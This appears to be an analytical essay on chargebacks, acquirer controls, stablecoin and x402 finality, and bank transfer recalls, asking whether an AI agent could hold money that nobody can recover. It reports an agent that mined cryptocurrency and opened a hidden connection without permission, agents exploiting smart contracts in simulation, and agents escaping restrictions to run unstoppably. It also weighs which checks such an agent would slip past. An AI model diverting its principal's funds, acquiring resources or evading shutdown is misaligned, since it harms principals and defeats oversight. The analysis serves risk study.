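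The same incentive affects companies that sell irreversible assets for reversible money. Suppose an exchange sells $500 of Bitcoin to someone paying by card. The exchange cannot take back the Bitcoin after sending it, but the cardholder can dispute the payment months later. If the cardholder wins, the exchange loses $500. It can reduce that risk by checking the buyer's identity, limiting early purchases or making the buyer wait before withdrawing the Bitcoin. These precautions might therefore be the main obstacle for an agent trying to convert its card takings or its principal's credit into something irreversible, even if no chargeback occurs.

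There is good evidence that regulators and processors want this sort of caution. The OCC says a bank should verify that a seller's business exists, get credit reports on the business and its owner where the law allows, look at recent statements from any previous processor, and check the industry's list of terminated sellers. Online sellers should get an especially thorough review.

The bank should compare an active seller's sales with the expected pattern every day. The handbook's example is an alert when sales exceed 110% of their average over the previous three months, which an agent would trigger if its sales jumped from $10,000 to $30,000 a month. The bank's contract should also let it delay payment while it investigates. These are a regulator's expectations from 2014, so they are weaker evidence of what every acquiring bank does today.

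Stripe's current terms give it similar powers. It can delay or cancel payouts before any customer complains, including payouts to stablecoin wallets, if it reasonably decides that a seller is likely to have excessive disputes, has acted suspiciously or has changed its business model in a way that increases Stripe's risk. Sellers also need Stripe's approval to use its payment service for cash disbursements or cash vouchers, which is consistent with processors being especially wary of exchanging card payments for something close to cash.

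Under a separate *Unacceptable Risk Policy* (2026), Stripe typically pauses payouts for 120 days when it decides that it can no longer serve a seller. The pause, which Stripe describes as industry practice, keeps the balance available for refunds and disputes. It is as long as the usual dispute window, so most complaints about recent sales should arrive before it ends. Stripe then reviews the account and may release the remaining money, hold it for longer or cancel the payout. It can also refund cardholders itself.

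But a pause affects only the money that Stripe still has. With payouts after two days, an agent selling $10,000 of reports a month would have roughly $700 waiting in its account, plus any reserve. The pause would hold that money and stop new payouts, but it would not recover the $54,000 in the earlier example. Stripe could try to debit the seller's bank account for chargebacks, with the same risk that the account is empty.

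### What acquirers expect to lose

The accounts of U.S. Bancorp (2026), the parent of a large US acquirer, give some idea of how often sellers fail to cover their chargebacks. On June 30, 2026, the company estimated that it could theoretically have to pay up to $157.0 billion on its sellers' behalf, roughly four months of card sales. It held $456 million in collateral and had recorded a liability of $51 million. For every $100 of potential chargebacks, it held 29 cents in collateral and expected to lose about 3 cents.

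Most of the collateral relates to airlines, which often sell tickets months before a flight. U.S. Bancorp held $358 million in collateral against $15.1 billion of tickets for future travel. That leaves $98 million for all its other sellers, or less than 10 cents for every $100 of exposure. The 10% reserve in the example is therefore much stricter than what U.S. Bancorp's ordinary sellers face.

These figures suggest that the acquirer expects nearly all sellers to pay their own chargebacks, and that it relies much more on choosing and monitoring sellers than on holding their money. The figures fit the view that the acquirer's caution works, but they would look much the same if most sellers were honest and solvent, and there is no way to distinguish the two explanations from the accounts.

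An acquirer with a very low average loss could still be badly exposed to a few agents that cheated on a large scale. Its recorded liability is an estimate for all sellers, including large retailers, and does not show how much fraudulent sellers took. The OCC warns that chargebacks from one fraudulent seller, or a group of related ones, can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars a day. If the sellers cannot pay, the losses can use up an acquirer's capital within days and cause the bank to fail.

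The argument from caution is most convincing for an agent trying to set up a new business, because the acquirer will want a real company and an identifiable owner before it accepts any payments. The argument is weaker for an agent working inside an established business, because the acquirer checks the business and its owners. An agent using the account of a principal with ten years of clean trading may pass every check. A sudden jump in sales could still prompt a review, but steady sales to satisfied customers probably would not, since the acquirer is looking for sellers who might cost it money.

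## The case that blockchain payments put an AI's money out of reach

An agent that takes payment in stablecoins doesn't need an acquirer, so no company checks it before the first sale, holds back a reserve, delays a payout or is liable for its debts. If the agent refuses a refund, no bank will reverse the payment.

Irreversible payment makes the most difference to agents that save their money, and limits on AI resources are also most important for such agents. If the agent that sold $60,000 of reports over six months under a 10% reserve had spent everything as it arrived, stablecoins would have added only the $6,000 in the reserve. If it had saved everything, customers paying by card could have disputed $40,000 of the sales, and the processor could have collected that sum from the reserve and the seller's account, leaving $20,000. With stablecoins, the agent would still have all $60,000.

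### What Marino and Juels argue

Marino and Juels make this case most fully. They start from the technical properties of cryptocurrencies and of smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that can hold funds and pay them out automatically.

Sovereignty means that no bank or government runs the system, so nobody can halt a transfer or close an account. Immutability means that once the network has accepted a transaction or a program, nobody can erase or alter it. Pseudonymity means that balances belong to addresses derived from cryptographic keys rather than to named people, so a victim may see where the money is without knowing who has it. The revised paper adds a fourth property, trustless exchange, in which a smart contract pays as soon as its conditions are met, so the two sides can deal without trusting each other.

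The paper derives three kinds of harm from these properties and illustrates them with one story. In it, an operator tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it likes, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract.

- *Autonomy* is the difficulty of stopping or undoing what the agent does. Nobody can remove the scheme from the blockchain, so it may go on attracting victims even after someone has switched off the agent.
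- *Anonymity* is the difficulty of connecting the harm to its source. Investigators may be unable to trace the scheme to the agent, or even to tell that an AI created it.
- *Automaticity* is the ease of finding helpers. The agent can promise automatic payment to suppliers, including honest ones who would never learn that they were selling computing power to an AI.

Autonomy is the harm that follows most directly from irreversible payment, but anonymity makes it worse. Unlike a cardholder, who can request a chargeback, the victim of the pyramid scheme would probably have to identify a defendant and go to court.

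Marino and Juels concede that exchanges, where people swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, can identify their customers and refuse to serve them. Companies that hold keys for their users can do the same, and stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens. Marino and Juels reply that people already evade these controls and that an agent could learn to do so too. They also accept that where these controls exist, they make the harms milder.

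The concession about stablecoins is important because agents mostly spend them. Software can pay for web requests through an open standard called x402. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the academic blockchain initiative IC3 that Juels co-edited, finds that x402 payments are overwhelmingly in stablecoins. The claim that nobody can stop a transfer or block a balance therefore fits bitcoin and ether much better than it fits stablecoins.

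### When a transfer becomes irreversible

On Bitcoin, computers called miners compete to add the next block of transactions, and one of them succeeds about every ten minutes. Sometimes two succeed at almost the same moment, and the ledger briefly has two versions. The network keeps whichever version accumulates more computing work and discards the other, so a payment that appears only in the discarded version has not been made.

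Each block added after a payment makes the payment less likely to be reversed. If an attacker controls a share *q* of the network's computing power, with *q* below one half, and is *z* blocks behind the accepted version, the chance of ever catching up is (*q* / (1 − *q*))^*z*. With 10% of the power and six blocks to make up, the chance is about 1 in 530,000. With 30% it is about 1 in 160, and with half or more the attacker eventually succeeds. An attacker who has been preparing a rival version in secret starts fewer blocks behind and has better odds. Many recipients wait for six blocks, or about an hour, before they treat a large payment as final, though the probability of reversal never reaches zero.

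Ethereum has an explicit point of finality. Under the design it adopted in 2022, validators deposit ether and vote on the state of the ledger. Time is divided into 12-second slots, each with room for one new block, and validators vote on a checkpoint every 32 slots, or 6.4 minutes. A checkpoint becomes final once validators with two-thirds of the deposited ether have backed it and then backed the next one. This normally takes about 15 minutes. Two conflicting versions of the ledger could both become final only if validators with at least a third of the deposits voted for both, and the protocol destroys the deposits of validators who do that.

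The delay of an hour or 15 minutes exists because computers need time to agree on which transactions took place. It gives the customer no right to dispute a payment, so discovering the fraud after two minutes is no better than discovering it after two months.

Allen and colleagues write that owning a bitcoin simply means being the recipient named in a correctly signed message on the blockchain, because the recipient can then sign a message passing the coin to someone else. A judge's order carries no valid signature, so it cannot transfer the coin. Officials have to obtain the signing key or pressure someone who has it, as they did to recover the bitcoin from the 2016 transfer.

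The users of a blockchain can also agree to change its records. In 2016, most of Ethereum's users adopted new software that returned ether taken from an investment fund called The DAO. Those who objected kept the old ledger going as a separate currency. But that was a response to a very large theft, and users are unlikely to organise another such change to recover $500.

Any dispute process has to be built on top of the blockchain. For example, the parties can pay into an escrow contract, which holds the money until they meet agreed conditions. Without such a process, the only safeguards are those that act before the agent signs a transaction. Allen and colleagues suggest spending caps, limits on how often an agent can pay, and circuit breakers that suspend an agent whose spending suddenly accelerates.

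*Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) offers a more formal safeguard, a proof that a suitably designed system will either do nothing or carry out the transaction it displayed to the user exactly once, even if the agent misreads the request or retries after an unclear result. The paper also states that no such system can tell whether the displayed transaction is what the user meant. The guarantee is therefore useful when a person checks the amount before approving it, but if the agent approves its own payments, the system will send the approved amount even if it is wrong.

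### Lobstar Wilde, AIXBT and the Alibaba agent

Marino and Juels open with three incidents, which support the argument to quite different degrees.

On February 20, 2026, the developer Nik Pash gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet containing $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to turn the money into $1 million, according to ForkLog. Strangers then created a token with the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply. Soon after, a user on X asked for 4 SOL, about $300, to treat a sick uncle, and the agent sent the user all of its new tokens.

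Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* reports that the agent sent about 52.4 million tokens instead of the intended gift of 52,439. They were worth roughly $250,000 on paper, but the recipient could reportedly sell them for only about $40,000 because there were few buyers. Marino and Juels put the value at $450,000, which shows how unreliable the paper price of such a token is. Pash blamed a session reset that had wiped the agent's record of its wallet, according to Tony Rabbit's *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens*.

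The incident fairly illustrates what a payer gives up. A bank that had made the same mistake could have asked the receiving bank to return the money and offered to hold it harmless. Pash had no receiving bank to call and could only appeal to the stranger. But here irreversibility cost the agent money. The gift of tokens a little earlier is better evidence of how an agent might grow rich. Strangers voluntarily gave it tokens with a six-figure paper value, and they would have had no ground for a chargeback even if the payment system had allowed one.

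AIXBT, an agent that posts commentary on cryptocurrency markets, lost 55 ether, about $100,000, on March 18, 2025, according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025). The cause is disputed. In Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*, the agent's own account says that someone "baited" it into paying and gives the loss as only 30 ether. Its maintainer says an intruder got into the dashboard and nobody tricked the agent. Marino and Juels describe a command injection attack, in which an attacker slips instructions to the agent. This is closer to the version the maintainer denies.

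On either account, the network carried out an order that the owner had not wanted, and ether has no issuer who could freeze it. The team moved to new keys afterwards, which protects what remains in a wallet but doesn't recover what has left it. Finality helped the thief and would help an AI thief just as much, but the reports describe a human hacker robbing an agent.

The third incident is the only one in which an agent was apparently acquiring something of value without permission. *Let It Flow*, a paper from an Alibaba-affiliated team, describes training an agent called ROME by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team at first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder, then checked the training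 records and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The agent had not been prompted to mine cryptocurrency, and its tasks did not require it.

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the agent used the servers' graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency and, separately, that it opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. Marino and Juels link the two, saying that the agent opened the connection in order to mine. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) describes only an attempt, which ended when alarms went off.

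Mining matters here because the network creates new coins for the miner, so there is no payer to request a chargeback. Alibaba lost computing time, which no payment system could have returned. But the paper doesn't mention any coins, wallet or spending. Irreversibility made no difference in this case, because a firewall and an attentive security team stopped the activity on servers that Alibaba controlled.

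In none of the three incidents, then, did an agent keep money that someone tried to recover. Truth Terminal, which Marino and Juels mention only in passing, is a better example of an agent gaining money. It received a wallet containing a joke token called GOAT and promoted the token until the holding was worth over $1 million. That wealth came from a rising price, so it did not need protection from chargebacks, but a falling price could erase it.

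### Takings from smart contracts

The evidence that agents could take other people's money on a blockchain comes mostly from simulations. In late 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working with Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested agents on copies of smart contracts that real attackers had already robbed. Together, ten models exploited 207 of 405 contracts and took a simulated $550.1 million.

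Some of those thefts may have been in the models' training data, so a stricter test used only contracts that attackers robbed after the period covered by that data. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 took a simulated $4.6 million from 19 of these contracts. Two of the 19 accounted for 92% of the money, so the total is a poor guide to what a typical success would bring in.

On October 3, 2025, the researchers also ran two of the models against 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, with simulated takings of $3,694. Running GPT-5 over all the contracts cost $3,476, leaving a profit of only $218, or $109 per flaw. But simulated takings on the stricter test had been doubling about every 1.3 months over the previous year, and much stronger models have appeared since. Allen and colleagues note that Anthropic's later Mythos model can find and exploit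 previously unknown software flaws by itself.

The researchers never touched a live blockchain, but other people moved money out of both contracts. An anonymous volunteer rescued all the funds exposed by one flaw and returned them to their owners. An attacker took about $1,000 through the other flaw, four days after the agents had found it.

Dispute windows do not help depositors when a flawed smart contract pays their money to an attacker. The depositors never ordered a payment that they could dispute, and no acquirer has promised to cover their loss. They can sue, or ask an exchange or a stablecoin issuer to block the money, but both options depend on finding someone who controls it.

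### What a wallet does not give an agent

Allen and colleagues call it a misconception that an AI agent with a wallet can earn, spend and survive on its own, a claim common among companies that sell such wallets. They distinguish two meanings of autonomy. An agent has intelligence autonomy if it acts on its own perception and learning, and execution autonomy if nobody can tamper with it or shut it down. Modern agents have a lot of intelligence autonomy. A wallet gives them automation, the ability to pay without waiting for a person's approval, but doesn't increase either kind of autonomy.

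An administrator can still switch off the servers that run the agent. Automation is also not unique to blockchains, since agents can make payments through conventional financial systems. Allen and colleagues do credit blockchains with neutrality, meaning that the network treats a payment from an AI like any other and is hard to censor.

This is a strong reply to the idea that a wallet frees an agent from its operator, but a weaker one to the worry about recovering money, because switching off a server does not move any tokens. Whether anyone can return the $500 depends on who can use the key.

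| Who can use the key | Who can return the $500 | What happens if the operator shuts down the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A custodian, on the agent's instructions | The custodian | The custodian still has the money and can return it |
| The agent and its operator | Either of them | The operator can return it |
| Only the agent | Only the agent | Nobody can spend it unless someone recovers the key |

In the first two rows, the blockchain is not a major obstacle. The customer needs a cooperative company or operator, or a court that can compel one. In the third row, a shutdown works like a freeze, which may be enough to limit what an AI can do.

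The hard case is an agent that has sole use of its key and that nobody can switch off. Marino and Juels describe products that move in this direction. For example, a partnership between the agent framework ElizaOS and the blockchain network Oasis lets developers run an agent on a decentralised network of secure hardware, designed to stop even the machines' owners from reading or altering what runs on them.

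The survey that calls the wallet claim a misconception also warns about "unstoppable autonomous agents". Someone might release one deliberately, or an ordinary agent might escape its restrictions and copy itself elsewhere. The two passages are consistent, because a wallet does not make an agent unstoppable. But an agent that was unstoppable for other reasons could use a wallet to keep paying for the computers it ran on.

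The survey cites research in which models made working copies of themselves on the same machine. In other tests, models completed many of the steps needed to spread to outside computers, such as renting cloud servers, but did not complete the whole process and had particular difficulty with identity checks. This somewhat supports the view that companies' checks on their customers limit an agent more than the reversibility of its payments does.

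The law also depends on intermediaries. Allen and colleagues explain that US financial regulation has mostly applied to businesses that exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, not to people who only hold and spend it. If an agent keeps its own key, deals directly with other agents and takes no direction from any human, it is unclear whom a regulator would enforce the rules against.

Such agents look rare so far. Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, examined ten projects that present themselves as AI investment agents on blockchains. Only three actively traded with pooled funds. Four had public wallet addresses, but even for those the researchers could not tell whether software or a person had started each trade, because a valid signature looks the same either way. They chose the ten for variety and prominence, so the proportion may not hold for the whole market. Their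 data end in November 2025.

Most of the sums under management were small by then. Yu and colleagues list $138,957 for Eliza, the best-known trading agent, and $17,485 for Truth Terminal. In a separate sample of 11 agents' treasuries, however, they found more than $30 million in paper gains, while the people who had bought the agents' tokens had lost a total of $191.7 million. Even with a right to chargebacks, most of those buyers would probably have had no grounds for a dispute, because their tokens had simply fallen in price.

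## The case for final payment between software agents

Many people who build payment systems for AI agents want payments to be final, for ordinary commercial reasons. A seller that has delivered something wants to be sure of keeping the money. Satoshi Nakamoto made this argument on the first page of *Bitcoin* (2008), the paper that introduced the currency.

According to Nakamoto, banks that can reverse payments cannot avoid mediating disputes, and the cost of mediation makes every transaction more expensive, so very small payments stop being worthwhile. Sellers also become wary, because any customer might take the money back later. They ask customers for more information than they would otherwise need and accept some fraud as unavoidable. Cash avoids these costs, but in 2008 nobody could pay over the internet without a trusted intermediary.

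Nakamoto also wanted "non-reversible payments for non-reversible services". Unlike a pair of shoes, a haircut can't be returned, so a customer who reverses the payment leaves the barber with nothing to resell.

Many of the things AI agents buy, such as computations and data, are like a haircut in that the buyer cannot give them back once the seller has provided them. *x402* (Reppel, Caspers and colleagues, 2025), the white paper in which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase set out the x402 standard, gives examples of what agents might buy, such as a stock price for $0.02, the classification of an image for $0.005 and a minute of computing on a graphics processor for $0.50. It lists the absence of chargebacks among the standard's main advantages. An agent might buy one such item from a seller it has never dealt with and never use that seller again.

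### What a one-cent sale has to pay for

Suppose the agent from the earlier examples stops selling $500 reports and sells single market figures at one cent each. The costs of taking cards then look like this:

| Cost to the seller | Amount | One-cent sales needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Processing one card payment | $0.30 plus 2.9% | About 30 |
| Receiving one dispute | $15 | 1,500 |
| Receiving a dispute, contesting it and losing | $30 | 3,000 |
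| Average cost of a chargeback, including staff time | $128 | 12,800 |

The processing fee is the one Reppel and colleagues use. The dispute fees are Stripe's US list prices, according to Chargeflow's *Stripe Dispute Fees* (2025). Stripe returns the second $15 if the seller wins. It also waives that fee for sellers who let Stripe's own software contest the dispute, according to its *June 2025 pricing updates for disputes*. The $128 comes from Mastercard's *What's the true cost of a chargeback for businesses?* (2025) and excludes the value of what the seller delivered.

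If a seller charges one cent per sale and pays a $15 fee per dispute, the fees consume all its revenue once one customer in 1,500 disputes a payment. Visa's threshold for fining sellers, 1.5%, is far too high to help here. At that rate, a seller with 100,000 one-cent sales would earn $1,000 and owe $22,500 in fees for 1,500 disputes.

The arithmetic is correct, but disputes account for less of the cost than it implies. If one payment in 1,000 leads to a $15 fee, disputes cost an average of 1.5 cents per sale, while processing costs 30 cents. The seller would lose about 29 cents on every sale even without any disputes. Some of the processing fee presumably pays for the dispute system, but it also pays for everything else involved in a card payment.

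Hardly anyone would dispute a one-cent payment. US card issuers spend $9 to $10 processing each dispute, according to Mastercard. They often find it cheaper to absorb a small loss than to pursue it. In one Mastercard study, card issuers wrote off an average of $17.90. The more realistic risk for the seller is a customer who disputes a bill covering thousands of requests.

This also means the dispute window offers very little protection on one-cent sales. An agent that sold a million worthless figures would take $10,000 and might never face a chargeback, even if every customer had paid by card. Making such payments final therefore removes much less protection than making a $500 payment final.

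### Disputes of legitimate purchases

Nakamoto's argument also depends on how often buyers reverse payments they should have honoured. Mastercard's *2025 state of chargebacks* (2025) forecast 261 million chargebacks worldwide in 2025 and 324 million in 2028. A later Mastercard article, updated in June 2026, projects 286 million for 2026 and 359 million for 2029. All four figures are estimates by the research firm Datos Insights, not counts of Mastercard's own transactions.

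Only some of these chargebacks are "friendly fraud", in which cardholders dispute their own legitimate purchases. Mastercard's report, which calls this first-party fraud, surveyed sellers and card issuers in Australia, Brazil, the UK and the United States. The two groups described their chargebacks quite differently:

| Type of chargeback | Share according to sellers | Share according to card issuers |
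|---|---|---|
| Friendly fraud | 21% | 13% |
| Fraud by someone else using the card | 24% | 59% |
| No fraud | 38% | 28% |
| Small amounts written off | 16% | Not a separate category |

If these shares held worldwide, there would have been between 34 million and 55 million cases of friendly fraud in 2025. Sellers' estimates of the two kinds of fraud add up to 45%, and some websites, such as ExpertSure in *Chargeback fraud*, wrongly give that total as the share for friendly fraud alone. Redo's *Chargeback statistics for 2026, with a named source for every number* (2026) quotes a more recent Juniper Research estimate of 22%, close to the sellers' figure for friendly fraud.

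Sellers and card issuers both have reasons to classify disputes as they do. A seller would rather blame the customer than its own product, and it must show that a purchase was legitimate to win the money back. Card issuers may label a dispute as fraud because no other option fits, as Mastercard acknowledges. Mastercard sells tools for preventing disputes through its subsidiary Ethoca, and it cites the chargeback totals in *First-Party Trust countering friendly fraud*, an announcement about another of its products. Chargeflow sells help with disputes, and Coinbase sells a way to avoid them. The figures may still be about right, but nearly everyone who publishes them benefits when chargebacks look like a large and growing problem.

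Many cases of friendly fraud are also honest mistakes. In Mastercard's 2026 research, 48% of consumers said they had disputed a legitimate charge by mistake, often because they did not recognise the seller's name. An agent with a complete record of its purchases should make fewer of these mistakes, but a principal who sees charges from dozens of unfamiliar sellers on a bill might make more.

The survey is weak evidence about one-cent sales because the average chargeback for digital goods was $77, enough to buy 7,700 market figures at one cent each. The survey is better evidence about an agent that sells whole reports. A customer could read a report and then falsely deny having ordered it, so that seller has a real interest in final payment.

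### One x402 payment

x402 builds payment into an ordinary web request. The seller's server answers the request with a price, and the buyer's software pays and asks again. A company called a facilitator usually checks the payment and submits it to the blockchain for the seller. Coinbase's *How x402 works* breaks the process into nine steps, which the table groups by whether the buyer can still back out.

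| Steps | What happens | Can the buyer back out? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The buyer's agent requests a market figure, and the server replies with the price and the accepted ways to pay | Yes, by doing nothing |
| 3 | The agent signs a payment of one cent and repeats the request | Only by cancelling the signed payment before anyone uses it |
| 4–5 | The facilitator checks the payment | As above |
| 6 | The server does the work | As above |
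| 7–8 | The facilitator settles the payment on the blockchain | No, once the transfer has gone through |
| 9 | The server sends the figure | No |

At step 3, the agent signs permission for one transfer of a fixed amount to a fixed address. In the *x402 Specification v2* example, the permission covers one cent in USDC and expires after 65 seconds. The facilitator checks the signature, the amount and the buyer's balance, and simulates the transfer to see whether it would work.

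The token standard behind these payments lets the payer cancel an unused permission, according to Eco, a stablecoin services company. But the cancellation has to reach the blockchain before the payment does. Coinbase's *FAQ* gives a settlement time of about one second, so a buyer would have to cancel almost immediately.

The buyer can therefore stop the payment only before the transfer at step 7, but the market figure doesn't arrive until step 9. After the transfer, as Coinbase explains, the payment is irreversible and any refund is a new transfer that the seller chooses to make. For immediate payments, *Refunds*, from the competing Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), also leaves it to the server to send the money back. A lawsuit or a freeze is not a realistic way to recover one cent.

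The order of the steps also exposes the seller, which does the work at step 6 before it can collect the money. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) reproduced failures affecting both sellers and buyers. In a test of x402's option for settling several payments together, the seller delivered the service and then could not collect because the buyer's balance was too low. In a test of MPP, the server accepted the payment and then failed to deliver. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) found that a buyer on an x402 test network could pay and receive nothing.

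Reppel and colleagues advertise x402 payments as having no chargebacks and no fraud risk. The stablecoin payments they describe do have no chargebacks, but this prevents chargeback fraud at most. A dishonest seller can still take the money and send nothing, or send a made-up figure.

x402 does not have to involve final payment, either. Coinbase has since handed the standard over to a foundation whose members include Visa, Mastercard and American Express, and the Linux Foundation (2026), which hosts it, describes it as supporting cards as well as stablecoins. The specification even suggests labels for ACH and SEPA, the bank payment systems whose direct debits consumers can reverse. A seller could use x402 to ask for a reversible payment, and the buyer's rights would then depend on the payment method it accepted.

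### Making small payments cheap without making them final

A payment can be final and still be expensive. Reppel and colleagues list payments on Ethereum's main network as irreversible, but put the typical fee at $1 to $5, several times the fixed fee on a card payment. Payments through x402 cost little because they use newer networks that process transactions more cheaply.

A seller can also reduce card fees by charging the customer less often. Suppose a customer wants 1,000 market figures, worth $10 in total. Using the prices in Coinbase's documents and the x402 white paper, the fees would be roughly as follows:

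| How the customer pays | Fees on $10 of sales | Does the payment system offer a dispute process? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate card payments | $300 | Yes |
| 1,000 payments on Ethereum's main network | $1,000 to $5,000 | No |
| 1,000 x402 payments through Coinbase's facilitator | $1, plus up to about 10 cents in network fees | No |
| One $10 card payment for a prepaid balance | $0.59 | Yes |

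The third row assumes that the seller has used up Coinbase's 1,000 free monthly transactions. Each further transaction costs a tenth of a cent, or 10% of the price of a market figure.

The prepaid balance is the cheapest option in the table, although the customer can dispute the payment. If one customer in 100 disputed a $10 payment and won, the $15 fee and the lost revenue would add an average of 25 cents per customer, for a total of 84 cents. But if each dispute cost the seller $128 instead of $15, the total would be $1.97 and x402 would be cheaper. A small seller that automatically gives up on every dispute would probably have a cost closer to 84 cents.

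Stablecoin companies also rely on grouping payments. Circle collects many signed x402 payments and settles them together to make payments below one cent economical. In *SoK*, a survey of payments between agents, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) object that card systems built for agents authorise each purchase separately, which works poorly for frequent small payments. That was a reasonable criticism of the product they examined, which Mastercard introduced in 2025. In June 2026 the company launched another product, described in Mastercard's *Agent Pay for Machines*, in which a business approves a spending limit once, its agent pays with digital vouchers, and sellers add up the vouchers before they ask for settlement.

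The case for making small payments final does not justify making large ones final. A spending limit caps what the buyer can lose, and a card network could similarly cap the seller's risk, for example by refusing disputes below $1 and keeping the usual dispute window for all other payments. Sellers of market figures would then avoid $15 fees for disputes over one-cent payments, while the buyer of a $500 report would keep the right to a chargeback.

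Prepayment works much less well when an agent buys from many strangers. To buy one figure from each of 200 sellers, an agent would need 200 balances, and at $10 each it would pay $2,000 in advance for $2 of information. This is the best argument for final small payments. An intermediary could hold one balance for all 200 sellers, but it would have to decide which buyers and sellers to admit. The x402 protocol was designed to avoid that kind of approval by letting buyers pay without an account with the seller or a bank's permission.

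Nakamoto rightly counts such checks as a drawback of reversible payment, but they also hinder an agent that has diverted its principal's money. At the white paper's price of $0.50 a minute, an agent with $500 in stablecoins could buy almost 17 hours on a graphics processor from a seller that needed to know nothing about it.

### Who bears the risk of non-delivery

Final payment means the seller need not worry that the buyer will take the money back, but the buyer may worry that the seller will not deliver. Mastercard argues that chargebacks let people buy with confidence. It has an interest in saying so, but McKenzie makes much the same argument about card guarantees and early internet commerce.

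Buyers can manage this risk themselves when purchases are very small. If a seller takes one cent and sends nothing, the buyer's agent loses only that cent and can go elsewhere. Paying per request can even be safer than prepaying, because a seller that disappears cannot take an unspent balance with it. This works best when the buyer can immediately check what it received, for example by opening a file.

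Paying in instalments works badly for the report with the invented interviews. The customer could pay in 50 instalments of $10 and check each chapter on arrival, but it took three months to discover that the interviews never happened, and by then all 50 payments would be final.

Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, make a similar distinction. They consider x402 the right design for data and other small, one-off purchases, but not for a flight, a plumber's visit or a freelancer's work, where the amounts are larger, buyers often cancel, and the seller should not have the money until it has delivered. They point out that none of x402's three standard payment methods includes a hold that lapses if the seller fails to deliver. They work for XDC AI and are proposing an alternative, so they benefit from finding a gap, but Coinbase's account of refunds confirms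 it.

Nakamoto saw this problem too, and proposed irreversible payments to protect sellers while adding in the same paragraph that "routine escrow mechanisms" could easily protect buyers. x402 began with final payment but no escrow. Coinbase's *FAQ* still describes escrow as something a future specification could add, although other developers have already built it on top of the standard.

### Agents that nobody can sue

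People keep their promises partly because a court can order them to pay if they don't, and because others may refuse to deal with them again. Xu (2026) argues in *The Agent Economy* that an AI agent has no legal status, so nobody can sue it, and that nobody can shame it, imprison it or fine it in any meaningful way. When two agents trade, neither can rely on the threat of legal action against the other. Xu concludes that settlement must not depend on trust.

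The premise is true of the agent itself, but a principal or account holder can usually be held responsible. Xu's argument applies fully only to agents that have their own key and no identifiable principal. Such agents are still rare.

Even for that agent, the case for final payment depends on whether it is buying or selling. Suppose it buys a $500 report from an ordinary company and pays by a reversible method. If it falsely disputes the payment, the company has nobody to sue, so the company has good reason to insist on final payment. If the agent instead sells the report to an ordinary company, takes a final payment and delivers nothing, the customer has nobody to sue. That gives the customer a reason to refuse to pay without some form of recourse.

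Xu's own solution is a form of escrow. In Xu's example, one agent hires another to carry out a computation and pays into a smart contract, which releases the money only after verifying a proof that the work is complete. Xu gives no argument for a payment that becomes final before delivery, as an ordinary x402 payment does. The solution also requires work that a program can check. A contract might verify a calculation, but it could not easily verify that someone had interviewed 40 retailers.

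For work that is harder to check, Xu suggests that agents build up a public reputation, which they would lose if they cheated. But Xu also wants any agent to be able to create its own identity without anyone's approval, so an agent with a bad reputation could abandon its identity and start again under a new one. An agent that had spent years earning a good reputation would still lose a lot by cheating, but a new seller planning to cheat its first few customers and disappear would have little to lose.

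Card payments already give customers recourse against a seller they can't easily sue, because the acquirer is liable for the seller's chargebacks. A final payment straight to an agent's wallet removes that protection in the case where the seller is hardest to hold to account.

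## How often bank transfers are recovered after they arrive

Bank push payments are a good test of whether anyone can take money back from an agent, because they become final quickly and no acquirer has promised to refund the payer. A true recovery has to come out of the recipient's account. Suppose a stranger deceived by an agent sends it $500 by bank transfer and realises the next morning that the story was false. The stranger's chances of recovering the money depend mostly on whether the receiving bank cooperates and how much of the $500 is still in the account.

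### When a bank transfer becomes final

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the US states have adopted, governs wires. It treats a wire as a series of payment orders, one from the sender to the sender's bank and another from that bank to the recipient's bank. The sender's bank can cancel its order until the recipient's bank accepts it. On Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's wire system, acceptance happens almost immediately because the recipient's bank gets the money along with the order.

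After acceptance, a cancellation normally needs the receiving bank's agreement. Article 4A also limits the grounds to orders the payer never authorised and mistakes in which the payer sent the money twice, sent too much or paid someone who was not entitled to it. A payer who was deceived into sending the right amount to the intended person doesn't clearly fit any of these. A court can still order the receiving bank not to release the money.

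Other bank transfers have similar rules. The two main instant payment systems in the United States are RTP, run by the bank-owned company The Clearing House, and the Federal Reserve's FedNow.

| Payment | When it becomes final | What the payer's bank can do afterwards | Can the receiving bank refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US wire | When the receiving bank accepts the order | Ask the receiving bank to agree to a cancellation | Yes |
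| RTP or FedNow | Within seconds | Ask for the money back | Yes |
| ACH credit | At settlement, usually the same or the next banking day | Reverse certain errors within five banking days, or ask for a return on other grounds, such as fraud | It can refuse a request, but must answer within ten banking days |
| SEPA instant transfer | Within about ten seconds | Send a recall, within ten banking days for a duplicate or technical error and 13 months for fraud | Yes, but it must answer within 15 banking days |

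Unlike a direct-debit refund, a recall often needs the payee's consent, and a dishonest payee can say no.

These rules do not override consumer law. McKenzie writes that Regulation E applies to transfers over Zelle, a consumer payment service, even though some US banks believe those transfers are final because Zelle has no procedure for reversing them. If an agent sent an instant payment from a consumer's account without authority, the consumer's bank might therefore owe a refund even if the recall failed. A stranger whom the agent deceived into paying has no such claim, because the stranger authorised the payment.

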